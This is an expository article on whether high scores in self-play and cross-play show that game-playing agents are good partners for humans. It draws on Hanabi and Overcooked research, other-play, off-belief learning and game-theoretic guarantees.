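# Whether a High Game Score Shows That an Agent Is Compatible with Human Players

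## What a game score measures and what compatibility with people means

Game-playing agents are programs that choose moves in a game. Researchers usually train and rank them by score, meaning the points or wins that a game awards to a player or team. A high score is good evidence that an agent is skilled at the game under the test conditions, but it is much less clear how well the agent will get on with human players. A well-known example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which a team can earn at most 25 points. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent called Other-Play averages 23.9 when its partner is a copy of itself. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave people the same agent as a partner, one person blamed its bad plays for a headache, and others gave up on it with comments like "I hate working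 with this thing".

Other-Play was a reasonable choice for such a test. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed it for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first. In their theory, though, the partners were other agents designed for the same purpose. The agent's score of 23.9 doesn't contradict the headache, because the score is an average over games with a copy of itself, while the headache reflects a person's opinion of it as a teammate.

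### The rules of Overcooked and Hanabi

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) observe in *OvercookedV2* that researchers who study cooperation between people and agents have relied mainly on two games, Overcooked and Hanabi. Both are common-payoff games, in which every player receives the same score, so nobody can gain at a partner's expense.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified research version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about a restaurant kitchen. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is directly in front of it, such as picking up an onion or putting one on a counter. The cooks must put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps, put it in a dish and carry it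 to the serving area. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, and they try to deliver as many as they can before time runs out, which was after 400 timesteps in the paper's tests.

What makes the game hard depends on the kitchen's layout. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything needed to serve a soup, so one has to pass things to the other. Both cooks can always see the whole kitchen in the original game. In the newer OvercookedV2, each cook sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe can vary, and a cook may have to watch their partner to work out something only the partner knows.

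Hanabi is for two to five players, and its peculiarity is that players see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, give the rules in full. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold five cards each in a game of two or three, and four cards in a larger game. On each turn a player does one of three things:

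- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that kind in one teammate's hand. This uses up one of the team's information tokens, of which there are eight at the start.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, draws another and recovers a token. A player can't discard while the team has all eight.
- **Play.** The player tries to add a card to a stack. If it is the next card in its colour, it stays there, and completing a stack earns back a token. If it isn't, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

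The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team has lost three lives, or when every player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. The team then scores one point per stacked card, but under the published rules, a team that has lost all three lives scores 0.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to tell everyone the colour and rank of every card they need. Players therefore have to read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out your one red card when the red stack needs a 1, you can guess that the card is a 1, since your teammate would have little reason to mention it otherwise.

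Some of these readings follow from common sense. Others are conventions, arbitrary ways of acting that work only if the partner follows them too. Regular players on the website hanab.live share a large written collection called the H-group conventions. Agents also develop their own conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would understand straight away.

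### Policy, reward, return and score

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each situation. It may be instructions that a programmer wrote, a trained neural network or, in the newest work, program code that a language model writes, tests and revises. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses this last method to produce its Hanabi and Overcooked players. A policy is usually written π(a | τ), the probability that the agent takes action *a* after the history τ, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. History matters in Hanabi because a hint from ten turns ago may still be the best clue to a card.

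The reward is the number that a learning agent is trained to maximise. In reinforcement learning the agent tries out actions over a very large number of games, and the training procedure shifts its policy towards those that brought in more reward. Adding up the rewards over a game gives the return. Since cards fall differently each time and a policy may involve chance, researchers work with the expected return, the average over all the ways a game could go:

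$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the agent gets one unit of reward for each point, the expected return is the average score. If γ is 0.99, a point 65 steps away is worth about 0.52 of a point now. Two-player Hanabi games between people last about 65 turns on average in the records released with *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). So even in a game with an official score, the number an agent is trained to maximize can differ from the score that researchers publish.

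A published Hanabi score also depends on how researchers count games in which the team loses its last life. If a team stacks 20 cards and then loses its last life, the official rules give it 0, but Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research would have given it 20. Studies still differ on this. Chirra and colleagues count such games as zero, while two earlier studies of language models with which they compare their results kept the points. Two Hanabi averages are therefore directly comparable only if both were calculated under the same rule.

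### Scores alone, against opponents, with copies and with people

The word "score" covers at least four measurements, and they differ in who else is playing.

In a game with no other players, such as many of the old Atari video games, an agent's score measures only how well it plays by itself.

A score against opponents counts wins or points gained at their expense. A famous example is DeepMind's program AlphaGo beating the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, a match that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) takes as a starting point. Go is a zero-sum game, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the second game, human commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but later analysis showed that it was excellent. An opponent's failure to understand a move does not hurt the agent, whereas a Hanabi partner who misreads a hint may throw away a card that the team needs.

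Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. In training, one learning process controls all the players and improves them together. In testing, the agent plays with a copy of itself, and researchers record the average score, called the self-play score. Both copies follow the same conventions, however odd, so this score can be high even if no outsider could understand them.

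Finally, the score with people is the result that a team of humans and agents achieves together. It is the only one of the four cooperative or competitive measurements that requires a human partner, and researchers report it least often because of the cost.

Between copies and people lies cross-play, which means testing an agent with partners that were trained separately from it. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the definition for two players. Take two pairs of agents, π₁ and π₂, each of which learned as a pair, and swap the partners:

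$$XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\Big]$$

The superscripts mark the seat, so the formula averages the scores of two mixed teams, one with the first player of pair 1 and the second player of pair 2, and the other with the first player of pair 2 and the second player of pair 1. Researchers usually train several pairs, test every combination and put the results in a square table. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the remaining cells hold the cross-play scores. The difference between the two averages is the self-play–cross-play gap. Wolski and colleagues read a large gap as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions. Gessler and colleagues add another possible cause, which is that an unfamiliar partner with slightly different moves or timing can bring an agent into situations that never came up in its training.

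In inter-seed cross-play, the most common kind, an agent's partners come from the same training method and differ only in the random seed used for each training run. In inter-algorithm cross-play, the partners come from different training methods. Neither kind involves people, so when a paper reports results with "previously unseen partners", it helps to check who those partners were.

### Imitated humans

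Researchers who want a more human-like partner without the expense of human participants can build a model from records of human play. The simplest technique is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what people did in recorded games. This is ordinary classification, where the input is what the player could see and the correct answer is the action the player took. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to that action and does not use the game score.

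A human proxy is a model built from human play that stands in for a person in tests. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked, divided the recordings in two, and trained a model to imitate the play in each half. Agents could train with one model. The researchers kept the other as the proxy, so that each agent was tested with a model of people whose games it had not learned from.

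Dizdarević and colleagues built more elaborate human proxies for Hanabi. They first trained models to imitate the play in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. Such models tend to go wrong in positions that those games don't cover, so they trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the imitated behaviour. They keep the proxies on a server, where other researchers can register an agent to play 1,000 games with them. They use proxies because tests with people are costly and hard to reproduce, while a proxy is cheap and the same for everyone.

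How well a model trained on human games stands in for people depends on the game records. The players on hanab.live are not beginners, averaging over 23 points in the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. Siu and colleagues also say such a model probably doesn't capture how people change their effort or strategy after they lose trust in a partner, as the frustrated players at MIT Lincoln Laboratory did.

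### Three meanings of compatibility

When somebody calls an agent compatible with human players, they may mean any of three things.

**Human-likeness** is how closely an agent's behaviour resembles that of human players. Researchers can measure it move by move, by testing how well a model predicts what a person does next, or over whole games, by comparing habits and styles. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) treats style as a dimension of decision-making in its own right, which researchers often overlook because they concentrate on rational choice. Human-likeness must be measured against a particular group of players, since an agent that plays like a hanab.live regular doesn't play like a beginner.

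**Joint performance** is how well a person and an agent do at the game as a team. The score with people measures it directly, but a high score doesn't necessarily show that they coordinated well. Carroll and colleagues point out that teams of people and agents have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but that this may have been due to the agent's individual ability rather than coordination. A strong enough player can sometimes succeed with little help from a teammate. That is harder in Hanabi, where an agent learns about its own cards mainly from what its partner tells it.

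**Acceptance** is whether people trust the agent, understand it and want to play with it. Researchers measure it by asking players. Siu and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions" and "I trust the bot to do the right thing", then added six of the answers together for a teamwork rating. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for the same purpose. In one of its studies, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two artificial agents, so that the same questions could apply to both human and artificial partners.

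An agent can have one of these properties and lack another. Carroll and colleagues trained Overcooked models to imitate human play, so the models chose the actions that people had tended to choose. Yet they sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as two cooks walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck model take a random action. These models were human-like in a sense but did not perform well. Even their likeness to people was limited, since no human cook would keep walking into a colleague. A model can resemble people in most single moves and still produce a whole game that looks nothing like theirs. Other-Play, in the opening example, played well with other agents, but people did not accept it.

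### Why score became the usual measure

The plainest reason is that games with people take much longer than simulated ones. The software that Bard and colleagues released simulates a turn of Hanabi in about 0.1 milliseconds, so a thousand games take a few seconds, plus the time the agents need to choose their moves. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, the 241 participants included in the analysis each took between 30 and 90 minutes to play eight games, or roughly 120 to 360 hours in total for fewer than 2,000 games. A learning agent may need many millions of turns before it plays well, which is more than people could feasibly play with it.

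People are also hard to measure. Bard and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding players, collecting enough games before they tire, and keeping out cues such as eye movements or the time a partner takes to decide. They also noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which distorts the records. Simulator scores avoid these problems, and two laboratories that use the same rules and counting method can compare their averages without arguing about anyone's judgement. Lin gives a similar reason for AI research's wider preference for rational decision-making, which is measurable and suits objective evaluation. Ross Allen, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, said that it is easier to improve "a very clean number" than to work in the "mushier world of human preferences".

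Plaat recalls that after AlphaGo's victories, audiences asked whether computers had finally become intelligent, a broad conclusion to draw from a few games of Go. Specialists have drawn a narrower conclusion that is more relevant here, that an agent that scores well with other agents will also score well with people, and that people will therefore like it. Other-Play had achieved a record Hanabi score with an unfamiliar artificial partner, and Allen explained that the team therefore expected it to do very well with people. They also expected people to like it, because "generally we'll like something better if we do well". Siu and colleagues find the same assumption in much of the reinforcement learning literature, often without any test with people.

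Chirra and colleagues tested their agents with bots that had learned from human games or followed human conventions. They caution that the results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

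## Theory: when a high score carries over to a human partner

Whether a score earned with other programs carries over to people depends first on the kind of game. There is a mathematical guarantee for two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, but not for games in which the players share a score, such as Overcooked and Hanabi.

### The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games

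The guarantee concerns Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a list of policies, one per player, such that nobody can raise their own expected score by switching to another policy while everyone else stays put. Write *u*(π, σ) for the agent's expected score when it plays π and its opponent plays σ. The opponent then gets −*u*(π, σ). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite game of this kind, as long as the players may randomise,

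$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma) = \min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi} u(\pi,\sigma) = v$$

The first expression is the most the agent can secure against an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply. The second is the lowest score to which a careful opponent can hold the agent. The two are equal, and game theorists call this number, *v*, the value of the game. Now take an equilibrium (π\*, σ\*). The opponent can't gain by leaving σ\*, and in a zero-sum game that means the agent can't lose by it:

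$$u(\pi^*,\sigma) \ge u(\pi^*,\sigma^*) = v \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

A human opponent's strategy is one possible σ. If the human blunders, the agent's score stays at *v* or goes up, even if the agent has never played a person. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, add that if the rules favor neither side, or the players alternate sides, *v* is zero, so an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average.

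It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the agent has found. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that optimal policies in these games are interchangeable. If two laboratories compute different equilibria and each supplies one player, the resulting pair is also in equilibrium.

The guarantee means that human mistakes can't hurt an equilibrium player, but not that they will help it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to choose each option a third of the time. Against a person who always plays rock, this policy only breaks even, while a player who noticed the pattern would switch to paper and win every round. The inequality also concerns only the score and doesn't limit how strange the moves may look. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake, but that didn't make it weaker.

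Trained agents also only approximate an equilibrium. If each player could still gain up to ε by switching policies, the agent's guarantee drops from *v* to *v* − 2ε, and nobody can calculate ε exactly for a game as large as Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an unusual tactic that lets even a person beat several superhuman Go programs. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that variants of this tactic still beat the program KataGo after defensive training.

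### Why the guarantee fails with more players or a shared score

With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the game is zero-sum. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Three players are in equilibrium when they are a third of the ring apart. Rotating that arrangement by any amount gives another equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium alone and takes their own place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced, even though each equilibrium is correct.

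An agent can still succeed with human players without a guarantee. Pluribus learned six-player poker mainly by self-play, without any human games, and Brown and Sandholm report that it consistently beat elite professionals. In the seven-player board game Diplomacy, however, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that self-play led to an equilibrium that doesn't fit with typical human play.

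Even in a two-player game, a high score may not carry over to a human partner if the game isn't zero-sum. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. To maximise their own money, the second player should accept any positive offer, but *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that people behave quite differently, out of fairness and ego. An agent that has practised only with money-maximising copies of itself could learn to offer very little, which earns a high score with those copies but fails with a person who would rather get nothing than accept an unfair offer.

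Common-payoff games have no such conflict of interest, but they usually offer many ways to earn the highest possible score. Each of these is an equilibrium, since there is nothing left to gain. Game theorists call the choice between them the equilibrium selection problem, and Chirra and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as a version of it. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that must swerve left or right to avoid each other. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time, even though each drives perfectly with its own training partner. Language is a more extreme case. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) says that self-play from scratch in a cooperative game with free conversation would almost certainly not arrive at English.

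Carroll and colleagues compare zero-sum and common-payoff games in two small examples. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the agent aims for the 8 points it expects them to reach together, but the person again makes a mistake and both get 1.

### A worked example: left, right or safe

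Suppose two partners simultaneously choose left, right or safe, without talking. The team gets 10 if both go left or both go right, and 0 if one goes left and the other goes right. If either chooses safe, the team gets 6. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) analyses almost the same game with different numbers. Suppose also that one partner is a person who goes left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time.

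Each of three simple agents always makes the same choice. The table gives *J*(*i*, *j*), the expected score when the agent in row *i* plays with the partner in column *j*.

| Agent | Left | Right | Safe | Person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal are 10 for left, 10 for right and 6 for safe. With the person, the scores are 9, 1 and 6, so left is still first, but right drops below safe. A self-play training run could end in either left or right, depending on the random numbers it began with, and its score of 10 doesn't distinguish between them. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average self-play champion earns (9 + 1)/2 = 5 with this person, which is less than the 6 earned by safe, the agent that came last in self-play.

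Cross-play among the three agents helps somewhat. Excluding the diagonal, left and right each average 3 and safe averages 6, which correctly suggests that left and right both depend on a convention. But these averages don't separate left from right, and they rank safe above left, the best agent for this particular person. The information needed to pick left is in the last column, which training never sampled.

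How much caution is worthwhile also depends on the human partner. If the partner goes left with probability *p*, the left agent earns 10*p*, the right agent earns 10(1 − *p*), and the safe agent earns 6. Left is best when *p* is above 0.6, right is best when it is below 0.4, and safe is best in between. The payoffs don't determine *p*, so estimating it requires watching people play.

The same kind of table shows how cooperation differs from competition. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can push an equilibrium player's score below what it gets against a copy of itself, which is the entry on the diagonal. In a common-payoff game, if a team's diagonal score is already the best possible, a new partner can at best equal it.

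### Other-play: dropping conventions that depend on labels

One response is to train agents not to settle on arbitrary conventions. In the paper that introduced other-play, Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get 1 point if they pull the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, the players can only guess, and their expected score is 0.1. Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9. Guessing among the other nine gives an expected score of 1/9, or about 0.11, but both players can independently pick out the inferior lever because it is the only one of its kind, and they then score 0.9. Other-play chooses that lever, while self-play, which trains an agent to get the highest score with a copy of itself, chooses one of the other nine.

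The general method uses symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling a game's states, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. If Φ is the set of all of them, other-play maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

This is the average score when the partner follows the same policy under a random relabelling φ. In training, each player sees the game with its own shuffled labels, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A rule like "a red hint means play your newest card" then stops working, and training doesn't reward the agents for learning it.

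In the worked example, left and right are interchangeable in this sense. Under random relabelling, the left agent's partner goes left only half the time, so the agent earns 5, and other-play selects safe, which earns 6. With the actual person, safe earns 3 points less than going left, but other-play can't make use of the person's habit because it ignores the labels that the habit depends on.

Hu and colleagues deliberately set labels aside, but people often rely on them. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York City would go to meet. People answer using what they know about New York, which is the sort of information the lever game leaves out. Human partners also rarely fit the assumptions of zero-shot coordination, which is meant for rational partners with no data on anyone's behaviour (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025, *Expected Return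 Symmetries*).

Other-play has difficulties even with its intended partners. Its designers must know the game's symmetries in advance. Treutlein and colleagues also showed that several incompatible policies can tie for the highest *J*ₒₚ, so independent runs may again pick different ones. They suspect this may explain the 8-point gap between self-play and cross-play for the basic version of other-play in Hanabi. They proved that a tie-breaking rule shared by all players would fix the problem, but argued against relying on one because strangers won't have agreed on an arbitrary rule in advance.

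Removing the conventions sometimes leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), two players try to pick the same card out of five. Other-play prevents a private rule such as "always green" but gives the players no other way to coordinate, and two players who choose at random match only one time in five. People would look at a card and follow each other's gaze. The researchers therefore gave the agents seven rounds of pointing before the final choice and let each one see where its partner's attention was, so that they could settle on a card during the game.

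Forkel and colleagues avoid the need for a list of symmetries by rewarding the agent during training for keeping its choices random, a technique called entropy regularisation. They prove that, in an idealised setting, a large enough reward for randomness makes training end in the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The policy can also be very poor, so agents trained this way can be perfectly compatible with each other and still all play badly.

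### Off-belief learning: dropping inferences about the partner

Other-play doesn't prevent every convention. For example, two Hanabi agents might use a hint about 5s to mean "discard your oldest card". Other-play relabels colours but not ranks, because ranks aren't interchangeable, so the agents can keep using this rule.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) targets the inferences that players draw from a partner's actions. If your partner tells you that a card is green, then it is green, because the rules don't allow false hints. The researchers call this grounded information. You may also conclude that the card is playable, but this is sound only if your partner names colours just for playable cards, which a stranger may not do.

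Off-belief learning uses two policies, one for interpreting the past and one for planning the future. At each decision, the agent considers every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits what it has seen. It weighs these arrangements as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen all the earlier actions. Then it looks for the action that leads to the highest score if everyone follows the new policy π₁ from that point on. In symbols, the value of a situation is

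$$V(\tau) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \tau, \pi_0)\, W(h)$$

Here τ is what the player has observed and done so far, and *h* is a full history, including hidden cards, that is consistent with τ. *P*(*h* | τ, π₀) is the probability of *h* assuming π₀ produced the past actions, and *W*(*h*) is the expected score if everyone follows π₁ from there. If π₀ acts at random, the partner's choice of hint conveys nothing beyond the hint's literal content. The agent still expects its partner to act sensibly later, so it learns to give hints that are useful to a partner who takes them literally.

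The researchers prove that a given π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ if the new policy's level of randomness is fixed. In principle, separate training runs therefore arrive at the same policy, which removes the equilibrium selection problem. They can also repeat the procedure, with level 1 starting from random play, level 2 using level 1 as its π₀, and so on. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes the result as a ladder in which each level allows more inference from past actions than the one below.

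Literal content is enough for the level-1 agent to average 20.92 points in Hanabi self-play, but experienced players also use information beyond it. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often a played card should fail if a player knew only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In 425 games from hanab.live, human players failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the calculation predicted. On the same turns, the card most likely to succeed based on literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards people chose failed 5.3% of the time.

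The same gap was 1.6 points for level-1 agents and 21.7 points for level-5 agents. The gap doesn't prove that both players shared a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces one. A level-1 agent is trained to disregard both kinds of clue. It may be easy for a stranger to understand but still miss much of what an experienced partner is trying to tell it. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) makes the broader criticism that methods built to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who use them.

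Neither other-play nor off-belief learning, in its basic form, gives an agent any information about people. Language models get a great deal from their training text. When they wrote policies for Chirra and colleagues, the only feedback came from self-play, yet independently written policies worked well together, even when they came from different families of models. Self-play scores can't have determined which of several equally good conventions the policies used. That choice probably came from the instruction to write for unknown partners, combined with the models' tendency to treat the same choices as obvious. If that tendency comes from human writing, it might also help with human partners, though compatibility between models doesn't establish this.

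### Equal scores, different behaviour

Human-likeness is a separate question from joint performance, because the reward does not determine much of an agent's style. In the worked example, the left and right agents earn the same self-play score but never make the same move.

Overcooked has many less obvious cases. A cook who needs to carry an onion three squares to the right and two squares up, across an open floor, has ten shortest routes. All of them take five moves, so the soup is ready at the same time. Similarly, if a cook has ten timesteps left and no soup is cooked or cooking, nothing can change the score, because a new soup needs 20 timesteps. With six possible actions per timestep, the cook has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, ways to spend the rest of the game, including standing in a corner and repeatedly walking into the other cook.

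Some researchers look for such differences on purpose. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, developed a training method that finds several good policies for one task, each with visibly different behaviour. The method in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) searches for a set of policies that differ as much as possible while each earns at least a fraction α of the best return. Lowering α enlarges the set of policies that qualify (*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, 2021). Two players who both earn 90% of the maximum can therefore differ at least as much as two who both earn all of it.

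Predicting an agent's behaviour from its reward requires an assumption about how it chooses between equally good actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that an optimal agent takes all optimal actions with equal probability, but acknowledges that an agent might break ties differently. Maximising reward also doesn't require varied behaviour. According to *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several common training objectives always have an optimal policy that takes the same action every time it faces the same situation. Groups of people, and most individuals, would vary their actions.

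*J* does not include acceptance unless the designers add it to the reward. In the experiment Siu, Peña and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, people clearly preferred a rule-based partner to Other-Play, although the scores did not differ significantly.

### When the score does carry information

Self-play scores are still a useful first check. An agent that can't deliver a soup when paired with a copy of itself probably needs more training before its conventions are worth examining. Wolski and colleagues discarded training setups with low self-play scores so that they wouldn't mistake incompetence for poor coordination.

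A score with people is more informative when the task is impossible without the partner. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, every delivery requires one cook to pass something and the other to use it. In Cramped Room, a capable agent could make all the soup while the person did nothing. A high self-play score in Forced Coordination is weaker evidence, because it shows only that two copies of the agent can pass things to each other. They may depend on a particular counter that a person would never think to use.

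It also matters whose points the score includes. In the Ultimatum game, unlike in a common-payoff game, an agent scored only on its own money can raise its score at its partner's expense. Counting both players' money would penalise offers that people refuse, because a refusal brings the total to zero. But a 9–1 split that someone accepts resentfully would still score the same as a 5–5 split.

Finally, a self-play score carries over when people act enough like the agent's copy. Suppose that a person takes *T* turns in a game, and on each turn has at most a probability δ of doing something that the copy wouldn't have done. With scores between 0 and *R*,

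$$J(\text{agent},\text{person}) \ge J(\text{agent},\text{copy}) - R\,\big[1-(1-\delta)^T\big]$$

The bracketed term is the largest possible chance that the person departs from the copy's play at least once, and a departure can lower the score by at most *R*. For the left agent, *T* is 1, δ is 0.1 and *R* is 10, so the formula gives 10 − 1 = 9, which is exactly the agent's score with the person.

The guarantee is much weaker for longer games. In a two-player Hanabi game of about 65 turns, the person takes about 32. If they differ from the copy on just 5% of those turns, the chance of a whole game without a difference is about 19%. For an agent like Other-Play, which averages about 24 with a copy, the formula then guarantees less than 4 points out of 25. Most differences lower the score by far less than its full value, so a real team should usually do better. How much better depends on which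 moves people choose and how the agent responds to them.

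## Tests with artificial partners: self-play, cross-play and imitated humans

Most evidence about agents as partners comes from games without human players. The agent plays with a copy of itself, with agents from other training runs, or with a model of human play, and researchers average the scores.

Tests with artificial partners are easier to run in large numbers than tests with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) studies a two-player version of Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, in which one partner fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters. The researchers ran 96,000 games between artificial partners, or about 270 hours of play at roughly ten seconds a game. Their planned experiment with people requires 100 volunteers for 8,000 team games.

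An artificial partner also stays the same, while a human volunteer learns over time. Another laboratory can therefore load the same artificial partner years later and deal it the same cards.

Gessler and colleagues call cross-play a "cheap and effective proxy" for coordination with strangers. They reason that if agents from separate training runs of one method can't work together, they are unlikely to succeed with other partners, let alone with people. A low cross-play score is therefore much more informative than a high one. Chirra and colleagues describe high cross-play between runs as necessary but not sufficient. This requirement applies to the training method rather than to each agent it produces. In the left-or-right example, the left and right agents fail with each other, but the left agent is the best partner for a person who usually goes left.

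### Partners from the same method and from other methods

Cross-play between runs of one method can hide a dependence on the way that method produces partners. Simmons and colleagues' experiment separates the two. They trained agents for the main engine in four ways:

- with "cognitively constrained" partners, which have human-like reaction delays and limited perception
- by population-based training, with a varied set of other learners
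- by fictitious co-play, with partners saved at different stages of their own training
- with a single partner that learned alongside the agent

They then tested every agent with new partners of all four kinds. The table gives the average return.

| How the agent trained | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
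| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One co-trained partner | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Fictitious co-play comes first in the left column and third in the right. Simmons and colleagues point out that constrained partners are the hardest for every agent, so an agent that trained with them starts from a low figure, which makes the improvement in the top row look impressive. When they compared pairs of agents only on partners foreign to both, the constrained-partner agent did about as well as the population-based and fictitious co-play agents.

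Mixing methods doesn't always hurt. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, put one copy of the language model Grok 3 Mini into Hanabi teams otherwise made up of a weaker model, o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The researchers call this preliminary evidence. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them may have more in common than two reinforcement learners do.

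### What the gap in Overcooked measured

A low cross-play score may mean that the agents have conflicting conventions, that they played badly in unfamiliar situations, or that they are weak players in general.

Gessler and colleagues use a small guessing game to show how easy it is to mistake unfamiliarity for a conflict of conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can work out the animal whichever button Alice presses. Players from ten separately trained pairs succeeded with their own partners but failed with the others, because each Bob knew only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob who had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random succeeded with every Alice, without needing to agree on a convention with any of them.

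To find out how much of the gap in Overcooked had this cause, the researchers let agents from different runs play together and saved every tenth situation. They then continued ordinary self-play training from those situations. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not settle on shared conventions.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, added situations | Cross-play, added situations |
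|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens already had almost no gap. The extra situations nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. In the other two kitchens, they more than doubled the cross-play score but left gaps of 71 and 44 points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap came largely from unfamiliar situations. Both cooks can also see the whole kitchen, so neither has information the other lacks. Gessler and colleagues therefore call the original Overcooked inadequate as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination, because an agent can do well on it without solving a coordination problem.

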